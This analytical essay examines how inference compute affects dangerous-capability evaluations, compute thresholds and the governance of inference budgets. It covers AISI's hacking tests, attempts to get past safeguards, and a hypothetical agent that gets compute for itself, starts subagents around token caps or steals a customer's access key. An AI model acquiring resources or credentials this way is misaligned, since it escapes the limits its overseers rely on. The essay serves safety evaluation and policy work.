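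Someone who regards compute as a resource can report 40% as the model's contextual capability, and that figure is complete and correct for a deployer who allows 50 million tokens. Because performance rises with the budget, there is reason to test again before anyone raises that limit. It is also important to know whether the agent could get more tokens for itself, since its reachable capabilities might then be greater than the test showed.

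If compute reveals capability, 40% is a lower bound, because the runs that hit the cap while still making progress were unfinished tests. The runs that stopped by themselves count as failures. But we can't yet credit the model with 55%, because nobody has seen it solve the additional exercises and the trend doesn't show which ones it would solve.

On the curve view, the evaluator should report the measured curve up to 50 million tokens and its slope at the end. Any extension of the curve beyond that point is a forecast and needs an uncertainty range that accounts for the remaining tasks.

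A run at 100 million tokens would be useful to all three of them. If the trend continues, doubling the budget should add 4.5 points, or about three more exercises. If it adds none, the evaluator should first check whether the runs used the extra tokens.

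## Whether inference compute can replace training

In AISI's tests, larger inference budgets raised scores without any change to the weights. Training a better model would have raised them too. If the two kinds of compute were fully interchangeable, calling one capability and the other a resource would only be a matter of labeling. But if some tasks need more training no matter how large the inference budget is, the weights contain something that inference compute can't supply.

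### Curves of equal performance

Training compute and inference compute per task can be plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, with a curve joining every combination at which models score 70% on some test. The slope of the curve shows how much more inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. These curves are often roughly L-shaped, because at either end, adding more of one kind of compute no longer compensates for having less of the other.

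In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks by having them play against themselves, then varied how many positions each one searched before a move, from one to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute per move, until it was searching only one position. Jones was surprised by how easily one could be exchanged for the other, and suggests that search takes little compute because it only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

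In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson extended this work to language models in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They estimated that the amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute varies by kind of task.

| Kind of task | Cut in training compute | Increase in inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 10 times | 10–100 times |
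| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | About 100 times | 100–1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 1,000–10,000 times | 100,000–1 million times |

The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific facts or very narrow skills. The last row is the least certain, because Villalobos and Atkinson extended a fitted curve over twice the range of their data, and because the gains from more attempts levelled off on an easier mathematics benchmark.

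They also found that in Hex, the amount of search needed to make up for less training depends on how well the programs play. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training. Near perfect play, training became a poorer substitute for search, and larger networks couldn't play perfectly without more search. So neither kind of compute fully replaces the other, even in a simple board game.

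Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, asked a more practical question. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a model 14 times larger, or keep the small one and give it more inference compute. How much more depends on how heavily people will use the model. If R is the number of tokens it will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on, and M is the increase in size, the small model can use

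M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its usual inference compute for the same total. (The 3 is there because training takes about three times as much computation per token as generating text.) With M = 14, the three workloads that Snell and colleagues tested give very different allowances:

| R | Inference compute the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times the usual amount |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

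Snell and colleagues ran the comparison on competition mathematics problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2. On easy and intermediate problems, or with light use, the small model with extra inference compute generally did better than the large model answering once. On the hardest problems, or with heavy use, the large model usually did better. They concluded that training compute and inference compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable".

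They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the small model solved it in 2,048 attempts. The hardest problems were therefore the ones it almost never solved, and revising or searching through its own answers rarely helped with them. They had also trained the model specially to revise its answers, because models at the time were poor at it. Current reasoning models may do much better on the same problems, so the result is better evidence that a limit exists than of where that limit is now.

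### The estimate from MIRI's fellowship

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) used public test results to measure the exchange rate between training and inference compute for recent models. Ruiloba Portilla wanted to know whether limits on training compute would still restrict dangerous models if developers could compensate by using more compute at inference. The work came out of a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

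Ruiloba Portilla matched scores and output-token counts from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's figures for training compute, most of which are estimates for closed models. The main analysis covers four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

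Models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference, but these two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14 (10^1.16). Both factors are within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most language tasks.

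Both figures probably overstate the extra computation, because they are counts of tokens, and a smaller model uses less computation per token. Chinchilla scaling, the usual method for training a model efficiently, increases model size by about 3.2 times for every tenfold increase in training compute. If the models followed it, 14 times as many tokens from the smaller one would take only about 4.5 times as much computation, and 25 times as many would take about 8 times as much. Many recent models depart from this method, so the correction varies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token, so 14 times as many tokens from the smaller model would still take about ten times as much computation.

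The comparison also involves models from different developers. One developer may have had better data than another, or may have trained a small model on answers from a much larger one. The small model's training figure may then leave out the compute used to produce those answers. The exchange rate is therefore a rough average that may not hold for a particular developer.

Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that scores levelled off at high token counts in every group. Later models scored higher with the same number of tokens and usually kept improving up to higher token counts, but the rate of improvement showed no consistent trend. These plateaus are evidence that inference compute can't replace training without limit. They are weaker evidence than a plateau for a single model would be, because a model that uses many tokens in an ordinary benchmark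 run may simply use more than it needs. The data also exclude repeated sampling, and models with far larger budgets were still improving in many of AISI's hacking tests.

The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger model scored higher throughout, but which model gained more from extra reasoning depended on the benchmark. The larger model's score rose 5.15 times as fast with extra tokens as the smaller model's on SciCode, a scientific programming test, while the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools. In general, the larger model gained more on harder benchmarks. Each rate comes from only two points, one at low effort and one at high, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

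Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference compute substitutes for training best on harder and longer tasks. The gpt-oss results support the opposite conclusion, because if the better-trained model gains more from each extra token, raising both models' budgets widens the gap between them. Snell and colleagues also found that the substitution worked best on problems where the smaller model could already make some progress, rather than on the hardest ones.

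### One substitution in numbers

Suppose a developer can train a large model with 10²⁵ operations or a small one with 10²⁴. The large model uses 2 × 10¹⁵ operations on each task, enough for a model with 100 billion parameters to generate about 10,000 tokens. If the 25-to-1 rate applies to computation, the small model needs 5 × 10¹⁶ operations to do the same task equally well. The table shows the combined total for training and use.

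| Number of tasks | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 × 10²⁵ | 1.00 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 million | 1.00 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁴ |
| 188 million | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 billion | 3.00 × 10²⁵ | 5.01 × 10²⁶ |

The small model saves about 90% of the compute for someone with a million tasks or fewer. For a popular service with 10 billion tasks, it uses about 17 times as much compute as the large one. Replacing training with inference compute is therefore wasteful for most businesses but efficient for a small group with a few valuable or harmful tasks. This makes it more important in the critical regime than one would expect from its commercial value.

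In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives a rule of thumb with nearly the same exchange rate. It treats each order of magnitude of extra inference compute as equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra training compute, and 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.7. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 operations. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that anyone could achieve this, because the small model's performance would plateau first.

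Developers can also take later inference compute into account when they train a model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted a formula for performance to 106 models, with model size, training data and number of attempts as variables. They set an inference budget equal to one pass through a model with 70 billion parameters, which is enough for 100 attempts by a model with 700 million. When each attempt takes this little compute, the best use of a training budget is a much smaller model trained on far more text than Chinchilla scaling recommends. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters. They also counted a task as solved if any attempt was right, so the advantage depends on having a good verifier to identify the correct attempt.

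OpenAI reports that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's log-perplexity (a form of pretraining loss, so lower is better), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In the OpenAI post itself, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that other techniques are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. If that is right, how well a model predicts is a distinct property of its weights, which inference compute can use but not replace. But people mostly want models to solve problems, and on many problems a worse predictor with more inference compute matches a better one.

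### How expensive answers end up in the weights

Developers can also use inference compute to train a model. Ord explains this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It began with a network that suggested moves in a given position and estimated who would win. A search program used the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, and so played better than the network alone. The program played 25,000 games against itself using this search. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games. The new network played better without search than the old one had, and adding search improved it further, so DeepMind could repeat the process. Jones's Hex programs learned by the same method.

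A language-model developer can do something similar by letting a model use a lot of inference compute on mathematics or programming problems, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training the next model on them. Muennighoff and colleagues did this on a small scale, using a different model to produce their 1,000 worked examples. In 2024, Snell and colleagues proposed repeating the process in a loop. They noted that such a loop generates few tokens compared with pretraining, the condition under which their small model could use the most inference compute.

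After this training, the weights can do with little compute what once needed a lot. Whether compute counts as inference or training then depends on how its output is used. Suppose a company uses 10²³ operations on attempts at hard problems. Those operations count as inference if the company sells the answers, but as part of the compute used to make its next model if it trains that model on them.

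The loop also shows a weakness in the idea of absolute capabilities. If the old model could solve a task with fifty million tokens, the task was already among its absolute capabilities. A new model that solves it with one million has gained no absolute capability on that task, although it is far more useful and possibly far more dangerous. On a scaling curve, the change appears as a shift to the left.

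Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example of how fast such shifts can be. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of reaching that score fell only about threefold. Such falls could come from training on a stronger model's reasoning, but also from shorter reasoning or better software and hardware. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for the loop are in place, since models are getting smaller relative to their training compute and inference is getting cheaper, but couldn't tell from public data whether companies are running it.

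Training a small model on a larger model's answers may not transfer all of the larger model's abilities. Epoch AI observes that models trained heavily on another model's output seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. A small model that matches its teacher's benchmark score may therefore still fail on unfamiliar tasks that the teacher could handle with a large inference budget. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 without training it on another model's output, on the principle that imitated intelligence is faster to acquire but harder to steer.

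### Rehearsing the next model

Evaluators could use extra inference compute to preview what next year's model will do, if that model will need much less compute to do the same things as this year's. They would take a model that has already passed its safety tests, run it with 100 times the usual inference compute, and assume that its successor will be able to do the same things with an ordinary amount. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested in 2023 that evaluators and safety researchers use extra inference compute in this way, and Brown calls large-scale test-time compute "a window into the future" that gives people time to prepare.

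A rehearsal improves safety because a dangerous ability may then appear first in a familiar model, at a price few people would pay, rather than in a newly trained model that nobody has studied and that hasn't yet had its safety training. The method works best on tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding a working attack on a test network or proving a theorem. Inference compute replaces the most training on these tasks, and evaluators can tell at once whether the model has succeeded.

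The faster the cost of a given result falls, the less far ahead evaluators can see with a hundredfold budget. Epoch AI estimates that the cost falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, for the cost of running a set of benchmarks, is a factor of 73, though other ways of averaging the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. In Brown's example, a capability that costs $1 million might cost $100 a year later, which is a factor of 10,000.

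| Fall in cost per year | How far ahead a 100-fold budget looks |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 73 times | 13 months |
| 10,000 times | 6 months |

AISI's hacking results allow a rough check. Raising the token budget 20-fold increased the best models' time horizon from about two hours to 14. If horizons at the smaller budget kept doubling every 4.7 months, later models would reach 14 hours without the extra tokens in about 13 months. If costs fell 10-fold a year, a 20-fold fall would take about 16 months. The two estimates roughly agree, although the 14-hour horizon is uncertain.

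But a multiplier that was large enough for past improvements may be too small for the next one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. One year at the new rate brings about as much improvement as seven years at the old one. Nobody knows how this translates into dangerous abilities, but an evaluator who chose a multiplier of 100 based on earlier generations of models would have good reason to raise it.

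Epoch AI says that more reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. A model's failure at a task, even with extra inference compute, is therefore only weak evidence about what its successor will be able to do, especially if the model's performance levelled off early. Success is strong evidence, because the successor will probably be able to do the same task with less compute.

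Even an accurate rehearsal predicts only what the successor will do on an ordinary budget. Newer models often gain more from large budgets, so someone who gives the successor 100 times as much compute may get results that the rehearsal did not predict. Evaluators would have to repeat the rehearsal with each new model. The rehearsal can also be dangerous, because the old model passed its safety tests on a much smaller budget. Raising the budget in stages, on an isolated system, would be safer than multiplying it by 100 at once.

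The successor may also behave differently from the model that stood in for it. Testing the stand-in can show that an attack is possible, but whether the successor would attempt one depends on its own training. Long runs are also hard to test. Brown writes that if models come to work for months at a time, the only way to be sure what one will do after a month is to run it for a month. Running 100 copies for a day uses more compute, but it only shows evaluators how the model behaves on its first day.

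## Who controls the budget and which budget safety rules should assume

A safety test with a limited compute budget is reassuring only if later users stay near that budget. Anyone who treats compute as a resource the model is given therefore has to show that somebody can withhold it. How easily they can do that depends on whose machines run the model and who holds the weights.

### Who can refuse

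A developer has the most control over a model it runs itself, and it already counts tokens because it bills for them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on inference, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service all report how many tokens each request uses, including reasoning tokens. They can also limit how fast a customer uses tokens.

But a developer can also raise its own budget. Its staff may run an unreleased model for weeks on a task no customer would pay for. Ord warns that the EU's training threshold requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the European market, so a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. Ansari cites a legal analysis under which the AI Act covers most internal use, but adds that nobody has worked out what this requires at the inference stage. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*,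 Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and the chip-hours used, separating research from internal and external inference. They designed the log to verify an agreed slowdown in AI research, but an auditor could also use it to see that someone had given a model an unusually large budget.

A cap on each session doesn't limit a customer who carries notes from one session to the next. An hourly limit is harder to get around. If the limit were 10 million tokens an hour, one account would need just over four days to use a billion tokens, but ten accounts could do it in ten hours.

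The developer's best defence is to look at many requests together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes safeguards that consider several conversations together, and stricter rules on hacking help for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why judging each conversation separately isn't enough.

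Nobody can withhold compute from someone who has the weights and enough chips. A billion tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $12 at AISI's estimated rate. Ord expects the cost of running open weights, like that of running stolen ones, to deter large-scale use more than it deters a few harmful tasks. He also notes that inference, unlike training, doesn't need one huge data centre. Users can spread it over many providers, which weakens chip export controls, the monitoring of data centres and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers.

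If an agent can get compute for itself, there may be nobody in a position to refuse it. It might have a cloud account, a company credit card or permission to start other agents. Latent.Space (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model can direct subagents, including agents that run other models, so a cap on one agent's tokens doesn't necessarily limit the total. Anything such an agent could do with the extra compute is already one of its reachable capabilities. An agent that is good enough at hacking could also steal a customer's access key and use tokens at that customer's expense. Its budget then depends partly on its own skills, so an evaluator can't assume that only outsiders set it.

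### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Outsiders can't always tell whether a developer has released a new model or given an old one a larger budget. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting that improves Gemini 3 Pro's performance on hard problems at inference. The setting explores several hypotheses in parallel, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% alone and 45.1% with Deep Think. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* that Deep Think cost 100 times as much. The gain therefore averaged 7 points for each tenfold increase in cost.

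In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on the same puzzles, and published no safety results with it. Google had done more for earlier versions. It published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), and said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get the first Gemini 3 Deep Think before subscribers did.

In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, thought it "seems nuts" to skip a safety report after such a large jump in capabilities. Calvin added that companies have a bad incentive if they attract criticism for disclosing risks but not for disclosing nothing. After correcting an earlier statement, Google said the increase in capability did not trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. It said it had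 done additional safety testing anyway and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the testing but considered both the delay and the claim that the testing was optional unacceptable.

Brown, who works for a competitor, thought the critics had missed the main problem. He reasoned that if performance depends on inference compute, anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for enough tokens could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's. A report on Deep Think alone would then achieve little, because the original tests of Gemini 3 Pro and every other leading model would be incomplete.

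Mowshowitz replied that this depends on the scaffold. If outsiders could build one as good as Google's, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such a scaffold at release, and its competitors should have done the same. If Google's scaffold was much better, Google needed to test that scaffold separately. Mowshowitz also argued that much of the work in using more inference compute is figuring out how to use it well. A product that lets anyone turn $1,000 into $1,000 worth of good reasoning gives attackers something they didn't have before, even if an expert could have built it.

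The updated Deep Think, the main example for this argument, turned out to run on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so most of the jump from 45.1% to 84.6% apparently came from the new model, and Deep Think added the last 7.5 points. Brown's general argument may still be right, but the release is poor evidence that outsiders could have got the same results by paying more to run Gemini 3 Pro. Developers should also disclose which weights a product uses, because critics and defenders had argued for days about the extra compute when Google had also changed the model.

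According to Mowshowitz's summary, Google's later safety reports found that, adjusted for its higher cost, Deep Think looks no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro. How long that reassurance lasts depends on how quickly the cost falls.

### Zero Energy at $168

AISI published an example of such a fall on 1 December 2026. It had tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest hacking test it had built. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that nobody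 had intentionally planted one in Zero Energy.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave the models a head start. The result is therefore much better evidence of what somebody could do with the weights after removing the safeguards than of what a customer could do with the public version. It doesn't mean that a customer with $168 can use that version to break into a well-defended company.

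The table shows two kinds of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded for a few hundred dollars, so a new model made the attack possible at these budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, cut the median cost by 61%. With $10,000, an attacker could pay for 23 typical runs of the earlier Astra model or 59 of the later one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which may explain much of the saving.

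Two medians on one network are too few to estimate how fast such costs fall in general, but they show how little protection a price can offer. A criminal group could easily have paid even $429, and a safety argument based on that figure would have been out of date within a few months.

Ord hoped that high inference costs would give society some time. If a new model needs 100 times as much compute per task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips. The first systems to match human workers might even cost more than the workers, so policymakers and safety researchers could study them before they had much effect on the economy. In software, at least, that period seems to have been short or never to have happened. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Latent.Space put the cost of using it as an AI engineer at under $6 an hour.

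### Twenty controls and one hard opponent

If price won't keep budgets small, somebody has to enforce a limit. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference, of which six monitor what a system is doing, seven verify the monitoring and seven enforce restrictions. The technology behind 15 of them, including token counts, rate limits and off-switches, is already in commercial use at a major provider.

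The missing tools are mostly those an outside inspector would need. Sealed areas of a chip can prove which program they ran, but Ansari estimates that providers need two or three years to offer this for ordinary use of their models. Mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer would take roughly five to ten years to become available. Ansari rates measuring each request's energy use as speculative because no provider in the survey offers it.

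Many controls also work much less well against someone who tries to defeat them. Ansari considered 12 possible opponents, combining three levels of capability with four roles (the developer, the deployer, the user and the person who modifies a model). Rate limiting was adequate against two of them, partly effective against four and not applicable to the other six. Token counting was adequate against three. No control was adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer.

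A deployer controls the system that reports to the inspector, so the deployer can lie about which model is running or interfere with the proof. Someone who can fine-tune the model can also remove its built-in restrictions, although restrictions in the surrounding platform may survive.

Ansari's ratings come from published research and companies' documentation, not from attempts to break the controls. A second person rated seven of the 20, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, so a few ratings could change. The finding about states is less likely to change, because a government that runs a model on its own chips has no provider above it to enforce a cap.

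Effective monitoring also reduces everyone else's privacy. Unlike records of a training run, which reveal a company's secrets, records of individual requests can reveal what its customers asked.

### What the legal thresholds count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserves some duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both totals include later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. Ord notes that the EU total also includes inference that a developer uses to train a model. Neither total includes the compute that customers or attackers use once the model is finished. Ansari found the same gap in the now-repealed US executive order, which set a reporting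 threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The California figure also looks high for current models. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, many of them considerably less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the totals include reinforcement learning, so SB 53's broad definition of training wouldn't put those models over the threshold. Anthropic may still be subject to the law because of a larger model. One reply to the post notes that Kaplan said only "most", so Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, may have used more.

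Another of Kaplan's comparisons shows that performance after pretraining can be a poor guide to a model's final capabilities. After pretraining, GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while o3 scored 149. The scores come from different test settings, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

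David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and so favour the richest companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) also reports his argument that the leading models are at roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the cutoff. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since most of 2026's Claude models are at less than ten times the proposed cutoff. The concern about costs remains, because a lower threshold would cover more companies.

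A lower threshold would still not account for how people use a model. Ord worries most about someone who takes a model below the threshold and uses perhaps 100,000 times the usual compute on a few important tasks. Many such attempts would fail because the gains from extra inference plateau, which also limits how far inference can replace training. Ord therefore doesn't want to abandon training thresholds. Large models also benefit from extra inference, and he expects that the most capable models will still be those with a lot of training.

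Ord considers two changes. One is to add a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. This would cover small reasoning models, but it would complicate the rule and blur the clear line that is its main advantage. By 2026, it would also have covered almost every serious model, since nearly all of them reason before answering. The other change is to regulate models according to what they can do in tests with large inference budgets. The AI Act allows this, because its AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on the model's capabilities. He says SB 53 does not.

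### Which budget a test should use

The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to match the efforts of likely misusers, but leaves them to work out how much compute that takes.

Earlier versions of the companies' policies did much the same. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had testers use a model's most capable settings with the best scaffolding available, and treated the result of any one round of tests as a lower bound. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for testing with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. Google's framework of February 2025 called for scaffolding that would make the tested system resemble what people would probably build. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies. None of these versions gave a budget in tokens or dollars, so outsiders couldn't tell from the policy whether a model had passed with one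 million tokens or a hundred million.

Brown's explanation is that companies developed most such frameworks in about 2023, before extra inference compute was very useful. That is less true of Google, which published the first version of its framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025, when reasoning models were already common (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025).

Brown thinks evaluators should estimate how well a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. He argues that if Google had done this for Gemini 3 Pro, a Deep Think mode built on that model would have changed little for safety, apart from giving casual users a good scaffold.

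In *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 ICML conference, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, and run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. For high-risk uses, developers would also keep full records of the model's reasoning for auditors. For open weights, where the developer can't enforce a maximum, Caparelli Piochi proposes only disclosure in the model card. These proposals could become annexes to the EU's Code without new research. However, a budget per call is the wrong unit for agents because, as the poster notes, one agent task can involve hundreds of calls. At 100,000 tokens each, 300 calls would use 30 million tokens even if every call stayed within the declared limit. The declaration would have to cover the whole task, and preferably everything one customer can use in a month.

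The obvious objection is cost. At AISI's cost for Claude Opus 4.6, a billion-token run would come to around $850. Running AISI's 71 hacking exercises ten times each would cost up to $600,000, compared with $6,000 at 10 million tokens per run. A leading developer can afford the larger sum before a major release, but a university or small company may not be able to.

Evaluators can save much of the money by raising the budget in stages and repeating only the runs that failed. If half of the remaining runs succeeded at each of three stages (10 million, 100 million and one billion tokens), the total would be about $187,000. A developer could also stop testing as soon as the model showed a dangerous ability, since that would be enough to justify restrictions.

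Any budget is also arbitrary, since there is no special reason to choose $1,000 over $500 or $5,000. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is arbitrary too, but lawmakers found it useful because everyone could see which side of it a model was on. A published budget would at least let critics argue that it was too low. A budget based on what a specific attacker can spend is easier to defend than a round number, although people will disagree about that amount.

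A budget in dollars has a further problem, because it covers only what the money buys on the day of the test. Let B be the most a likely misuser would spend, g the factor by which the same weights get cheaper to run each year, and t the number of years the model will be available. Then

test budget = B × g^t

If B is $1,000, g is 2 and t is 3, the evaluator should spend $8,000 at today's prices. The value of g here is invented. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of getting a given result falls 5- to 10-fold each year, but that is probably too high for g because it covers any model, including new ones that will have their own tests. However, better scaffolding may let the old weights achieve more with the same number of tokens, which would require a larger margin.

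The developer of a hosted model can limit t by promising to retire or retest the model. Open weights remain available indefinitely, so the formula gives no final budget for them. Their developer would need another reason to believe that more compute won't help, such as a plateau that holds up under several protocols.

### Cleared at ten million, run at a billion

Suppose an evaluator has a model attack a simulated power company ten times, with 10 million tokens per run. Every run fails, and the developer releases the model. A year later, someone runs the same weights with a billion tokens, and the model breaks into a real power company. Latent.Space reports that GPT-6 Astra stays coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread, so a run of that length is realistic.

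Someone who regards compute as a resource would say that the model entered the critical regime because someone gave it more compute. On this view, the test was accurate for 10 million tokens, and whoever allowed a billion should have asked for a new test first. But if a customer could put together a billion tokens from ordinary sessions, no one separately decided to grant them. The attack was already possible on the day of release, and the developer should have tested for it then.

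If compute reveals capability, the model was already dangerous when its training ended. The operator who supplied the extra tokens discovered the danger but didn't create it. On this view, the developer and the evaluator should have kept raising the budget until more compute stopped helping or the budget exceeded what any likely attacker could use.

A defender of the curve view would reject the choice between capability and grant, and would say that the evaluator measured performance at one point on the curve while someone else relied on the result at another. On this view, the clearance should have specified the token budget (10 million), the test protocol, and whether performance was still rising at that budget. The operator would then have known that the larger run was untested.

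Strictly enforcing the original cap might not have prevented the attack. Suppose each run of 10 million tokens has a 2% chance of success. There is an 82% chance that all ten test runs fail, so the model will probably pass. If 100 attackers later make one independent run each, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. Together they use a billion tokens, although nobody has raised the cap. Evaluators therefore need to consider how many people will attempt an attack as well as how many tokens each can use.

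The person who should have checked is the one who made the last decision that could have kept the compute from being used.

| Where the model runs | Last chance to refuse | Who should test at a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's service, with an enforced limit on total use | When the developer raises the limit | The developer, before raising it |
| On the developer's service, with limits only on each session | At release, unless monitoring connects the sessions | The developer, before release |
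| On anyone's machines, from open weights | When the developer publishes the weights | The developer, before publication |
| Inside an agent that can obtain compute | When someone gives it money, accounts or network access | The developer before release, and the deployer before granting access |

For open weights, the resource view and the revealing view lead to the same advice, because publishing the model also hands over every future decision about its budget. The choice between the views matters in practice when a service enforces a compute limit, because the developer can then postpone the expensive tests until it wants to offer more compute. Postponing them is safe only if the weights stay secure. If someone steals the weights, the thief controls the budget, as with an open-weight model, but the tests that should have come before release haven't been run.
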